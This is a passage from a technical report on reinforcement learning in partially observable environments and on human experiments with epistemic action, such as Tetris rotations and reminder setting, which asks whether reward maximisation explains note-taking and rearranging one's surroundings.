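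The standard model of this problem is the POMDP, which adds two things to an MDP. One is a set of possible observations. The other is a function $O(o|s', a)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Since the agent can't see the state, it keeps a belief state $b$, which assigns a probability to every state it might be in. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

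$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o|s', a) \sum_s p(s'|s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action took the agent to each state. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look the same. A robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. Each move goes the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way otherwise, and a move into an end wall leaves the robot where it was. Suppose it tries to go east and doesn't see the goal. Its probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 change from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries again and still doesn't see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly confident that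 it's at the eastern end, even though all the cells it has seen look the same.

A correctly calculated belief state is a Markov state. It contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future, so the Bellman equation holds again, with beliefs in place of states. The reward for an action is its average over the states the agent might be in:

$$\rho(b, a) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s, a)$$

Averaging reward over the agent's beliefs gives the reward it should expect, if its model of the world is correct. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that this looks odd, because the agent seems to earn reward just for believing that it is somewhere good. But the agent can't choose its beliefs, because the update rule determines them.

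### The tiger problem

In Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example, an agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the prize and −100 for opening the door with the tiger. The agent can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's true position 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the problem starts again.

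If the agent opens a door immediately, it can expect $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$. If it listens once and hears the tiger on the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is then worth

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$$

which is still a bad bet. If it listens again and hears the tiger on the left again, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97$$

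and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the two cancel and the agent is back at 0.5. All that matters is how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other:

| Lead for one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
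| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

These values leave out the penalty for listening. Reaching a lead of two takes about 2.7 listens on average, so an agent that opens a door at that point gets a net reward of about 4.0 per tiger. Waiting for a lead of three takes about 4.2 listens and raises the net reward to about 5.2. Yet the best policy that Kaelbling and colleagues calculated for an endless series of tigers was to open a door at a lead of two, because time spent listening delays the next reward. Counting the step it takes to open the door, a lead of two averages about 1.08 per step and a lead of three about 0.98. With only one tiger and no discounting, the agent should wait for a lead of three. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the best policy waited for a lead of five.

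The agent listens because listening helps it choose the better door and so earn more reward. It gets no separate bonus for gaining information, and the same reward determines how long it should listen. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish actions that gain information from actions that change the world, because most actions do both. For example, a robot that drives into a dead end learns from the crash that the way is blocked.

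So reward alone explains epistemic action in an ideal planner. But Otto's case differs from listening because he writes down facts he already has rather than learning new ones.

### Why an ideal planner keeps no notebook

A planner with a belief state retains all the useful information from its past observations, so it gains nothing by recording that information in the environment. In the corridor, a robot that remembers which end it saw last can already choose the right direction, and sliding the cone would only delay its reward. An ideal planner would therefore leave the cone alone, just as Hanna and Corrado's optimal agent never takes a thought action.

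Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000), a much more general ideal agent, also has a well-defined way to maximise reward in a non-Markov world, because it uses its whole history. It doesn't need to know how its environment works or assume that its observations are Markov. It considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It might act to gather information, but it wouldn't need an external record of what it had observed. No real agent could work this way, since AIXI is unbounded and no computer can run it, as Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) note in *The World Is Bigger!*.

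Harutyunyan and colleagues could take this as support, because pure reward maximisation gives an agent no reason to write notes for its own later use. But real agents forget, and when the model includes forgetting, maximising reward again gives the agent a reason to write notes, just as it gives a corridor robot without memory a reason to slide the cone.

### The cost of exact planning

Optimal planning with partial observation is out of reach even in quite small worlds. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that finding the best policy for a fully observed MDP takes polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With partial observation, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time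 limit. Computer scientists widely believe that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, most likely, even unlimited computation in advance wouldn't let an agent carry out an optimal policy efficiently, because choosing each action would still take too much time or memory. A designer therefore probably couldn't solve the problem once and give every robot a compact set of instructions.

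Planning is easier when the search is limited to policies that can be written compactly, but it is still hard. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best small policy for a fixed number of steps is complete for the class NP^PP. Researchers think this class is easier than PSPACE but still well beyond efficient algorithms. When the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case of some problems, such as determining whether any plan has more than a given chance of success.

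Kaelbling and colleagues developed a faster exact method, but as of 1998 it was impractical for problems with more than about 15 states and 15 observations. They used an approximation to find a very good solution to a navigation problem with 89 states and 16 observations. They also showed that an agent doesn't always have to calculate its beliefs while it acts. In the tiger problem, it can keep a running count of how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. But there is no general limit on how much an agent may need to remember, and some problems with only two hidden states require it to count without an upper bound.

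These results apply to any agent, whatever motivates it, so a preference for tidiness doesn't make a PSPACE-complete problem easier to solve. But an agent can change the problem it has to solve. Putting the cone in cell 2 turns the corridor into an ordinary MDP, for which a very simple policy is optimal. This is probably the best argument for Harutyunyan and colleagues' emphasis on acting on the surroundings instead of reconstructing the past. The theorems don't cover what would motivate an agent to move the cone, and an agent that had to plan exactly before moving it would gain nothing.

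### What an agent can do without memory

Two situations are aliased if the agent's observations don't distinguish them, like cells 2 and 4 in the corridor. The simplest response is to treat each observation as if it were a state. The agent then learns a memoryless policy, which depends only on what it observes now.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed how much reward an agent can lose this way. Their example works like a pair of pedals, one up and one down. Pushing the raised pedal gives a reward of 1 and swaps their positions. Pushing the lowered pedal gives a reward of −1 and changes nothing. The agent can't tell which pedal is up.

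With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that could see the pedals would earn 10. A memoryless agent that always pushes the same pedal earns −8 at best, because it gains 1 on the first step and loses 1 on every later step. Choosing a pedal by coin toss raises the expected return to 0. Alternating between the pedals earns at least 8, because only the first push can be wrong, but it requires the agent to remember which pedal it pushed last.

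The gaps between these returns grow in proportion to the rewards, so an agent can lose an arbitrarily large amount of return by confusing just two states. Singh and colleagues conclude that one can't rely on learning algorithms to get only slightly worse when a problem is only slightly non-Markov.

Singh and colleagues also found that, unlike in an MDP, there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state. In the corridor, a memoryless robot that goes right at every plain wall reaches the dock from the window but not from the plant, and one that goes left reaches it from the plant but not from the window. No memoryless policy is best from both ends, so the goal of maximising return doesn't determine what the robot should do until someone specifies how often it will start at each end. They recommend maximising the average reward per step instead. They admit that their definition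 of an optimal policy is somewhat arbitrary, because the only reason to rule out policies with memory is to save computation.

Finding the best memoryless policy can be hard too. *Learning Policies with External Memory* credits Littman with proving that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm always solves it. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, 1994) nevertheless presents a tractable method for learning policies that include some randomness. The two results are compatible because an agent can keep improving its policy without ever reaching the best one.

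### One-step updates and whole returns

Many algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means adjusting one estimate towards another. The simplest, TD(0), moves its estimate of an observation's value towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next observation. The alternative is to wait until the run ends and average the returns that followed each observation.

The difference is small in an MDP but can be large when observations are aliased. For the corridor robot that always goes right at a plain wall, TD(0) wrongly gives the window and the plant the same value, as the Bellman equation does. Averaging whole returns gives the correct values, because the average for the window includes only runs that passed through it.

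Singh and colleagues proved that TD(0) converges in a large class of POMDPs, but generally to the wrong values. Q-learning, a related algorithm that estimates the value of each action, has an additional problem. In an MDP, it can learn the best policy while following almost any other policy, as long as it keeps trying every action. In a POMDP, however, the agent's behaviour during learning affects how often each hidden state lies behind an observation, and therefore what the agent learns. Two robots with the same reward in the same corridor could learn different values because they explored differently.

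Whole returns include the effects of every chance event until the end of the run, so an agent may have to average many of them to get a reliable estimate. Algorithms with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 offer a compromise between whole returns and one-step updates. They combine predictions over different numbers of steps, so that credit can pass directly from a reward to actions several steps earlier. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes experiments by Loch and Singh in which one such algorithm, sarsa($\lambda$), often did very well with memoryless policies.

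Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026), in *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics*, try to deal with the mismatch directly. On a walk that returns to its starting point, the climbs and descents must cancel out, so if a surveyor's measurements of them don't cancel, no map of heights can fit them all. Similarly, in a non-Markov problem, there may be no set of values that fits all the differences a learner measures between observations. Zhang and colleagues split the error into a part that some set of values could explain and a remainder, and train a network to make the remainder as small as possible. They report significantly better performance in non-Markov tasks.

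All of these methods use the same reward, so when one succeeds where TD(0) fails, the reward must have contained enough information, and TD(0) failed to use it.

### Learning to leave a mark

Harutyunyan and colleagues' claim about credit assignment concerns pairs of habits like writing notes and reading them, where each is useless without the other. The following example is invented for this report, but it is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how reward affects each habit.

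A robot with no memory sees a light on its left or its right, with equal probability. It can then make a chalk mark on the floor or not. Later it comes to a fork, where it can see whether there is a mark but not where the light was. It earns 1 if it turns towards the side where the light was, and 0 otherwise.

Let $m_L$ and $m_R$ be the probabilities that the robot leaves a mark after a left or right light. Let $t_1$ and $t_0$ be the probabilities that it turns left when it sees a mark or a clean floor. After a left light, it turns left with probability

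$$m_L t_1 + (1 - m_L)\,t_0 = t_0 + m_L (t_1 - t_0)$$

The same formula with $m_R$ gives the probability of turning left after a right light, which would be a mistake. The overall probability of success is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[t_0 + m_L(t_1 - t_0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - t_0 - m_R(t_1 - t_0)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,pq$$

where $p = m_L - m_R$ measures how far marking depends on the light, and $q = t_1 - t_0$ measures how far turning depends on the mark.

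If $p$ and $q$ are both 0, the robot succeeds half the time, and changing either one alone makes no difference, so the robot has no reward incentive to start writing or reading. The success rate is 0.505 if both are 0.1, 0.625 if both are 0.5, and 1 if both are 1 or both are −1. When both are −1, the robot marks right lights and turns right at marks. The mark can mean left or right, as long as the robot writes and reads it the same way.

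Learning starts slowly when both habits are weak. The success rate rises by $q/2$ per unit increase in $p$, and by $p/2$ per unit increase in $q$. If the robot changes $p$ and $q$ at these rates, each habit strengthens the other and both grow exponentially. Starting from 0.1 each, they reach 1 after about 4.6 units of time. Starting from 0.01 each, they take about 9.2 units, so making the initial habits ten times weaker only doubles the time. If $p$ and $q$ start with opposite signs, the weaker one usually changes sign to match the stronger. Both shrink to 0 only if they are exactly equal and opposite, and in practice the randomness of learning would upset that balance.

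Suppose the robot marks 55% of left lights and 45% of right lights, and turns left at 55% of marks and 45% of clean floors. Its overall success rate is then 0.505, and it would take about 40,000 runs for the difference from 0.5 to reach two standard errors. The robot needs far fewer runs if it compares its own actions. After a left light, it succeeds 55% of the time if it leaves a mark and 45% of the time if it doesn't, and a few hundred runs of each are enough to detect that difference.

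This works only if the robot credits marking with the final result. With one-step updates, the value of marking is the estimated value of seeing a mark at the fork. For this robot, 55% of marks follow a left light, so that value is

$$0.55 \times 0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.45 = 0.505$$

The value of a clean floor is also 0.505, so the robot has no reason to mark the floor more often after a left light than after a right one, even though doing so would help. It can still learn to read its marks, because the reward comes immediately after the turn. Once it always turns left at marks and right at clean floors, it succeeds 55% of the time. But marked and clean floors then both have a value of 0.55, so its marking never improves. A robot that learned from whole returns would discover that, after a left light, it now always succeeds if it leaves a mark and always fails if it doesn't.

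Harutyunyan and colleagues are therefore right that the standard Bellman equation can hide the benefit of a note. But the reward still reflects that benefit, and a different learning rule can find it, as agents that have learned to use external memory show.

The case for reward is weaker when leaving a mark carries a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.2. After a left light, a mark raises the chance of success by $q$, so marking is worthwhile only if $q$ is greater than 0.2. A robot that starts with $q$ at 0.1 will learn to leave fewer marks after either light. As marks become rare, it has fewer chances to learn what they mean, and it may stop leaving them altogether, even though the benefit of perfect note-taking would far outweigh the penalty. Sliding the cone in the corridor is similar, since it uses up a step before the robot knows how to benefit from it. A robot could avoid this problem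 by first learning to read marks left by someone else, which would give it a high $q$ before it had to write anything.

### Auxiliary losses

Another way to help a slow learner is to give it something else to learn. A loss is a measure of error that a neural network's training tries to reduce. An auxiliary loss measures error on an additional task, such as predicting the next camera image, and engineers add it to the loss for the main task:

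$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \beta\, L_{\text{aux}}$$

The number $\beta$ determines how much the extra task counts. Both tasks use the same early layers of the network, so if learning to predict images makes those layers respond to doors and walls, the agent can use the same features to choose where to go.

These losses help partly because reward carries little information. If a run lasts 100 steps and ends in success or failure, its result carries at most one bit. If the camera shows one of four views at each step, predicting the views could provide up to 200 bits. Most of that might be useless for the task, but some will help the agent distinguish situations that matter.

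Harutyunyan and colleagues treat the popularity of auxiliary objectives as a sign that reward isn't enough. Another explanation is that reward is enough but sparse. One could test this by training an agent on reward alone for much longer. If it catches up with an agent that has the auxiliary loss, sparse reward was the only problem. If it stops improving at a lower level, the cause could be either the objective or the learning rule. For example, the chalk robot with one-step updates stops improving at 55%, but it could reach 100% with the same reward and a better learning rule.

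In practice, slow learning can be as bad as no learning. An animal that needed many winters of hunger to learn to store food would starve during its first. So even if reward is merely sparse, an agent may need extra help to learn in the time it has.

An auxiliary loss may not help with every habit the agent needs, though. Suppose the chalk robot's network has to guess, from the floor at the fork, which light was on. This could make it attend more to marks, which would help it read them. But it would not teach the robot to leave more informative marks, because the loss trains only the network's predictions.

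To encourage writing, a designer could reward the robot for making the light easy to infer from the floor, with a bonus such as $\beta p^2$. The bonus pushes $p$ away from 0 at a rate of $2\beta p$, which doesn't depend on $q$, so the robot would start to leave informative marks before it could read them. This comes closer to the separate drive that Harutyunyan and colleagues have in mind, and it shows how such a drive could be useful. Unlike a loss that trains only predictions, the bonus also changes the robot's goal. With a large enough bonus, the robot would go on leaving informative marks at a fork where both turns gave the same reward.

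### A world bigger than the agent

Javed and Sutton (2024) suggested that even a very large network would not remove these problems by building itself a Markov state. Their big world hypothesis holds that the world is bigger than any agent in it. Such an agent may not have the capacity to learn the best fixed policy, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one to suit its current circumstances, as a taxi driver might keep up with the roadworks on this week's routes without ever learning the whole city.

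*Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety, explains that an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through every possible course of action. An agent that is part of its environment can't do this in any straightforward way, because an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would already be as big as the whole agent. An exact belief state poses the same problem, since it needs a probability for every way the world might be.

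Researchers have often represented a big world by limiting the agent, for example its memory, computing power or energy use. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such limits can be arbitrary, and that they prevent researchers from studying what happens as agents get larger. They instead make the agent part of the environment. One environment they suggest is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Cells following this rule can form a computer that runs any program, so a finite patch of the grid could in principle be an agent, and the grid would always be larger than that agent.

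Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the patch is equivalent to an agent with internal memory acting in a POMDP with infinitely many states, if its surroundings affect it only through its inputs. This supports Harutyunyan and colleagues' view that lacking a Markov state is normal for agents and not a flaw that better engineering will remove. But it counts against their suggestion that the boundary between agent and environment depends on having such a state, because the agent here has an exact boundary even though it is made of the same cells as its surroundings and can't observe most of them.

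Lewandowski and colleagues also propose an objective for agents in a big world, which they call interactivity. It uses algorithmic complexity, $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs the sequence $x$. An agent's behaviour, in their definition, includes both what it observes and what it does, and its interactivity is

$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

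The second term is the length of the shortest program that outputs the future when given the past. A pianist who plays one note forever scores low, because a short program could describe her playing even without the past. One who hits keys at random also scores low, because her past playing doesn't help predict what comes next. A pianist who keeps developing earlier themes into complicated new ones scores high.

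No program can calculate algorithmic complexity in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues approximate it with prediction errors. They compare a predictor that continues to learn with a copy that has stopped learning. The agent scores well by seeking experiences that the first predictor can learn to predict but the frozen copy can't. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its score on this measure, and that an agent that stops learning is no longer optimal. An agent that maximises reward, however, can find the best policy in a small enough world and then stop learning.

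This doesn't show that reward maximisation fails in a big world, because reward already favours adapting if an agent can earn more by continuing to adapt. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that interactivity could also serve as an auxiliary objective to encourage exploration. They speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour at or below that level, including behaviour that maximises reward.

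One experiment trained networks to maximise interactivity when an agent could observe only its own actions. Networks with ReLU, a common non-linear component, failed to sustain their interactivity. Purely linear networks sustained theirs by producing slowly changing waves of actions, and did much better with more layers. The experiment left out the outside world to isolate the ability to keep learning. The agents had no surroundings to arrange, so the results don't show whether an agent that maximises interactivity would change its surroundings, for example by moving a cone or writing a note.

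## Experiments on how people use their surroundings to think

Unlike those linear networks, people can arrange their kitchens, desks and notebooks to help them think. Psychologists have recorded how people do this, counted the extra moves they make in video games and measured how much money they will give up for a reminder.

### Arranging things to think with

Kirsh classified the arrangements he observed by whether they make it easier to choose, to perceive or to compute.

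He gives an example about choice from his own kitchen. He washes vegetables by the sink and chops them at a board where he keeps his knives. When he finds a dry tomato by the sink, he knows to wash it. He doesn't have to consider slicing it or remember how far he has got with the salad.

Jigsaw players sort pieces into piles of similar colour or shape, which gives them fewer pieces to search through. Sorting also helps them see small differences, because when all the pieces in a pile are blue with two sockets, a slightly wider socket stands out.

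Scrabble players make computation easier when they shuffle their tiles in the hope of noticing a word. Kirsh also cites an experiment by Chambers and Reisberg (1985), who asked people to form a mental image of an ambiguous figure, such as one that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Nobody could find the second interpretation in their mental image, but everyone found it after drawing that image on paper. The drawing contained only what they had put there, so it helped them to interpret information they already had.

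Kirsh's examples make it plausible that people arrange things in order to think, but they don't show how often people do this or whether it helps. In a video game, researchers can count moves and compare them with the score.

### Extra moves in Tetris

In Tetris, pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time down a narrow screen. The player can move a piece sideways, rotate it or drop it. A complete row disappears and earns points, and the game ends when incomplete rows fill the screen. Kirsh and Maglio chose this game for *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994) because players have so little time. A piece falls one square every 200 milliseconds at first, and every 100 later. If people under this much pressure still make moves that don't help to place the piece, they probably make such moves almost everywhere.

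Kirsh and Maglio recorded every keystroke and the state of the board as people played Tetris. They compared the results with a standard model of planning, in which a player looks at the piece, decides where to put it, works out the shortest series of moves and then carries it out. Pieces appeared in a random orientation and rotated only anticlockwise, so a piece with four orientations should need 0, 1, 2 or 3 rotations equally often, or 1.5 on average. The players rotated pieces more than this model predicts. They also started rotating earlier than it predicts, occasionally within 100 milliseconds, when part of the piece was still hidden above the screen.

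Kirsh and Maglio argue against the explanation that the players were acting on a first guess and then correcting it. A player who rotates a piece too far needs one to three more keystrokes to recover, at an average of about 250 milliseconds each, so skilled players would do better to wait than to keep acting on bad guesses.

Kirsh and Maglio think many of the extra moves were epistemic. Rotating a piece as it appears can reveal its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds early. Different shapes enter in different columns, so the column sometimes identifies a piece when its visible part doesn't. None of the players interviewed had noticed that the columns differed, but players were more likely to rotate a piece early when its visible part and column together left its shape in doubt. This is good evidence that early rotations are for gaining information.

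The evidence about later rotations, when the whole piece is visible, is weaker. Kirsh and Maglio suggest that players rotate the piece on the screen to avoid rotating it in their heads. They estimate that a quarter-turn on the screen takes as little as 100 milliseconds, plus perhaps 200 to select the button, while a quarter-turn in the head takes 800 to 1,200. The estimate for mental rotation comes from a pilot study in which three players judged whether two pieces were the same shape or mirror images.

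That estimate seems to include the time players took to look at both pieces and press a button. Reaction times in the pilot ranged from about 0.6 to 1.3 seconds for pieces that differed by 0 to 180 degrees. A half-turn therefore added at most 0.7 seconds, and a quarter-turn about 0.35. On these figures, rotating the piece on the screen saves very little time, although it may still be less tiring or strain memory less.

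Early and late rotations also have different implications for Harutyunyan and colleagues' third premise, that spatial action comes from lacking a Markov state. During an early rotation, part of the piece is off the screen, so the player lacks information about the world. Once the whole piece is visible, the player lacks only the result of a calculation, as does Kirsh's child with the lettered blocks.

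In about 1% of drops, players first moved the piece to the wall and back, apparently to count squares and check that it was in the right column. This was the clearest epistemic action, because it took the piece away from where they wanted it and so can't have been a step towards placing it. They did it more when dropping from higher up, where a mistake was more likely. Experts dropped pieces from an average of about 16 squares up, but from about 20 when they had checked against the wall.

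Kirsh and Maglio explain all these moves by weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. They compare the player to someone shopping for a camera, who should keep visiting shops until the expected saving from one more visit no longer justifies the trouble of going. This explanation is instrumentalist, but they add that while we can calculate what another price is worth to the shopper without knowing how she thinks, we would need to know what a Tetris player is computing at that moment to calculate what a rotation is worth.

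### Whether experts make more extra moves

If epistemic actions are an efficient way to think, players might make more of them as they improve. Maglio and Kirsh (1996), in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, tested this by following two beginners through about 20 hours of practice each. They counted rotations that were not on the shortest path to a piece's final position, and used only the slow parts of each game so that changes in speed wouldn't affect the comparison.

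They report these counts for one player, LA, who made extra rotations with 4% of pieces as a beginner, 5% as an intermediate and 7% as an expert. Meanwhile, he became faster at the usual rate for someone learning a skill.

Maglio and Kirsh argue that these rotations were not slips of the finger, because slips should affect all shapes equally and LA's extra rotations were more common with some shapes than others. But some shapes need more keystrokes, which gives a player more chances to slip. Their evidence about timing is better. When LA made an extra rotation, the piece had usually reached its final orientation early, about 0.7 seconds after it appeared instead of 1.1. He may have kept rotating it to help himself decide where to put it.

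Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, reached the opposite conclusion with a much wider range of players. They recorded 173 games by 59 people at two tournaments, whose best scores in the qualifying round ranged from 867 to 236,305. They used five criteria to find moves that might have been epistemic:

- the player moved the piece both left and right;
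- the player moved it to a wall and then back the other way;
- the player moved it to a wall and left it within three squares of that wall;
- the player rotated it both clockwise and anticlockwise;
- the player rotated it in one direction through more orientations than it has.

By every criterion, such moves were rare among the best players. Nobody who scored over 100,000 made either kind of wall move with more than 2% of pieces. One player scored over a million in a single game of 1,281 pieces. He rotated a piece too far once, rotated a piece in both directions five times, and never moved a piece to the wall and back.

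Moves that met two of the criteria, moving both left and right and rotating too far, were most common among players somewhat better than the weakest, and less common among stronger players. This could reconcile the two studies. Destefano and colleagues estimate that Maglio and Kirsh's players would have scored no more than about 10,000 after their 20 hours, so LA, as an "expert", may still have been at a level where these moves become more common with skill.

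The rise is hard to interpret, though, because a player who changes plan makes much the same moves as one who is checking something. A player who moves a piece to the right-hand wall and then three squares back might have been counting squares from the wall, or might have meant to leave the piece there and then seen a better place. Destefano and colleagues point out that changes of plan could also follow an inverted U. Beginners are busy learning the controls, players with some practice often see a better place halfway through a move, and experts may choose well the first time.

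The decline at high skill doesn't depend on resolving this problem. The criteria count changes of plan and slips as well as epistemic actions, so if the total is near zero, there can't be many epistemic actions of those kinds. But the criteria can miss rotations that a player needed anyway and also found helpful to look at. They also miss early rotations, because pieces in this version of the game appeared whole. Destefano and colleagues don't count early rotations as epistemic, since thinking can't reveal the hidden part of a piece. The definition used here does count them, and this study doesn't show that experts make fewer of them.

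A later study, *The "Cognitive Speed-Bump"* (Lindstedt and Gray, 2020), compared ten novices, ten regional tournament players and ten players from the 2016 Classic Tetris World Championship. For each piece with four orientations, novices made an average of 1.13 unnecessary presses of the rotation buttons, regional players 0.76 and world-class players 0.02.

Most of these extra presses may not have been epistemic. The game had a button for each direction of rotation, so two presses were enough to reach any orientation. Novices and most regional players relied on one button, and used three presses where one press of the other would have worked. If a piece needed each of the four rotations equally often, this habit alone would add an average of 0.5 presses per piece.

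World-class players used both rotation buttons, which saved presses but required more thought. At the fastest level they completed, they made their first move after 126 milliseconds with a piece that has four orientations, and after 57 with a piece that doesn't rotate. They spent the difference, about 70 milliseconds, choosing a direction, which saved two presses whenever one press of the other button could replace three. As the game got faster and left less time for presses, the best players did more of the work in their heads.

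Harutyunyan and colleagues cite experts who rotate pieces more than they need to. This may be true of people who have played for 20 hours, but it isn't true of the best players. The pattern fits the earlier view of Gray and others that people have no general preference between using the world and using their heads, and choose whichever takes less effort or time. Someone who believes in a separate drive could reply that the best players already fit the game so well that they have nothing left to arrange. This is consistent with the data, but the drive would then lead people to make extra moves only where saving effort would too.

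### Choosing between memory and reminders

Researchers can't tell from Tetris how much reward a player gives up by making an extra move, because nobody knows how the game would have gone without it. *Optimal Use of Reminders* (Gilbert, Bird and colleagues, 2020) used a simpler task in which the best choice can be calculated.

Participants see numbered circles in a box on a screen and drag them to the bottom in order. Some circles briefly appear in a different colour, and participants must remember to drag those to the edge of that colour instead when their turn comes. If circle 7 first appears in blue, for example, it must go to the blue edge after circle 6 goes to the bottom. Participants can set a reminder by moving the circle next to the blue edge as soon as it appears, so its position shows where it has to go. This is spatial action in Kirsh's sense, like leaving a roll of film by the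 front door.

Participants choose between relying on memory and using reminders, which earn them fewer points for each coloured circle they get right, for example 6 instead of 10. The lower number varies. On other trials, the experimenters make everyone use memory or everyone use reminders, to measure how accurate each person is with each method.

If someone gets a proportion $p_M$ of the coloured circles right from memory and $p_R$ with reminders, then the two options pay the same on average when reminders earn

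$$r^* = 10 \times \frac{p_M}{p_R}$$

points each. Researchers call $r^*$ the optimal indifference point. In *Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle* (2025), which used this task alongside brain imaging, participants were right 60.4% of the time from memory and 95.7% with reminders. For someone with those averages, $r^*$ is 6.3. They should use reminders if each circle earns 7 points that way, and rely on memory if it earns 6.

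A person's actual indifference point is the rate at which they choose each option equally often. The bias towards reminders is the optimal point minus the actual one. If someone with these averages had an actual point of 5, their bias would be 1.3. At that rate, they would earn 6.0 points per circle from memory but only 4.8 with reminders, so they would give up about a fifth of their expected points each time they chose reminders.

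In three experiments, Gilbert and colleagues found that people used reminders significantly more than they should have, even when choosing well earned them more money. People who showed this bias tended to show it again when tested later. If reward means pay, these people did not maximise it. They gave up some pay to organise their surroundings, as we would expect if people had a separate drive to organise.

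### Low confidence

The bias could also arise because people try to maximise their pay but misjudge how good their memory is. Gilbert and colleagues found that people tended to underestimate their own memory, and that those who underestimated it more also had a stronger bias. Someone who gets 60.4% of the circles right from memory but expects to get 50% will think reminders are worth using at any rate above 5.2.

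*Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (2025) reports that people set more reminders when they feel less confident, even after accounting for how good their memory actually is. This holds both when confidence varies with the difficulty of the task and when some people are generally less confident than others. The study also found that more compulsive people set fewer reminders, and that overconfidence explained only part of the difference.

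When Gilbert and colleagues advised participants which option was likely to earn them more, the bias disappeared. This is consistent with people misjudging their memory, but they may also have followed the advice simply because it was given.

In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, Engeler and Gilbert (2020) tried to stop people from underestimating their memory. Participants in one group predicted how well they would do and then learned how accurate their predictions had been. After this training, they no longer underestimated their memory, while a control group still did. But both groups still used reminders too much, with no significant difference between them, so low confidence can't be the whole explanation for the overuse.

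### Effort and incentives

Holding several colours and numbers in mind is unpleasant, and people might accept lower pay to avoid it. In *Excessive Use of Reminders* (2020), Sachdeva and Gilbert tested this by paying one group according to their points and another a flat fee, reasoning that people would be more willing to make an effort if it earned them money. The bias towards using reminders was smaller in the group paid by points but did not disappear.

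How experimenters describe the choice also matters. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* (2022) found that people chose closer to the optimum when the experimenters emphasised the points they would lose by using reminders. Low confidence still predicted the bias under both descriptions, so the wording had a separate effect. Some of the bias may therefore come from paying too little attention to this loss.

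Habit could also contribute. Outside the laboratory, setting a phone reminder takes a few seconds and doesn't reduce anyone's pay. Setting one whenever in doubt is therefore sensible in everyday life, and people may carry the habit over to a task where it is less sensible.

### A value-based model

*Cognitive Offloading Is Value-Based Decision Making* (Gilbert, 2024) presents a computational model of cognitive offloading, which means using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, as people do when they write things down. In the model, each item held in memory takes up some of a limited capacity. A reminder takes up none of it but requires a little physical effort. The best strategy balances the use of memory and effort against the value of remembering each item.

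Suppose you have four errands, worth 10, 8, 3 and 2 to you. You can hold two in your head, with an 80% chance of remembering each, and each one you write down takes 1 off your total. If you write down the two most valuable errands and hold the other two in your head, you can expect $18 - 2 + 0.8 \times 5 = 20$. Writing down the two least valuable ones instead gives $5 - 2 + 0.8 \times 18 = 17.4$, and writing down all four gives 19. So the best plan is to write down the two most valuable errands and keep the others in your head. If you then take on a fifth errand worth 3, you would need to write down a third, because you can hold only two in your head.

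Gilbert's simulations reproduce three findings from experiments on people. People prefer to offload valuable items, and they offload more when there is more to remember. Those who save some items externally remember the other items better, but are more likely to forget the saved items if the reminders disappear.

A model like this partly answers the complaint that an instrumentalist can invent whatever penalty fits the behaviour. Its main penalty comes from limited memory, which psychologists can measure with separate tests. Ball et al. (2022), in *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity Predict Benefits to Memory*, used such tests and found that people with less working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time, benefited more from reminders. They also note that people generally set more reminders as a task becomes more demanding. The model would predict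 both results without a separate drive to organise, though people may still have one.

### What a bias towards reminders can show

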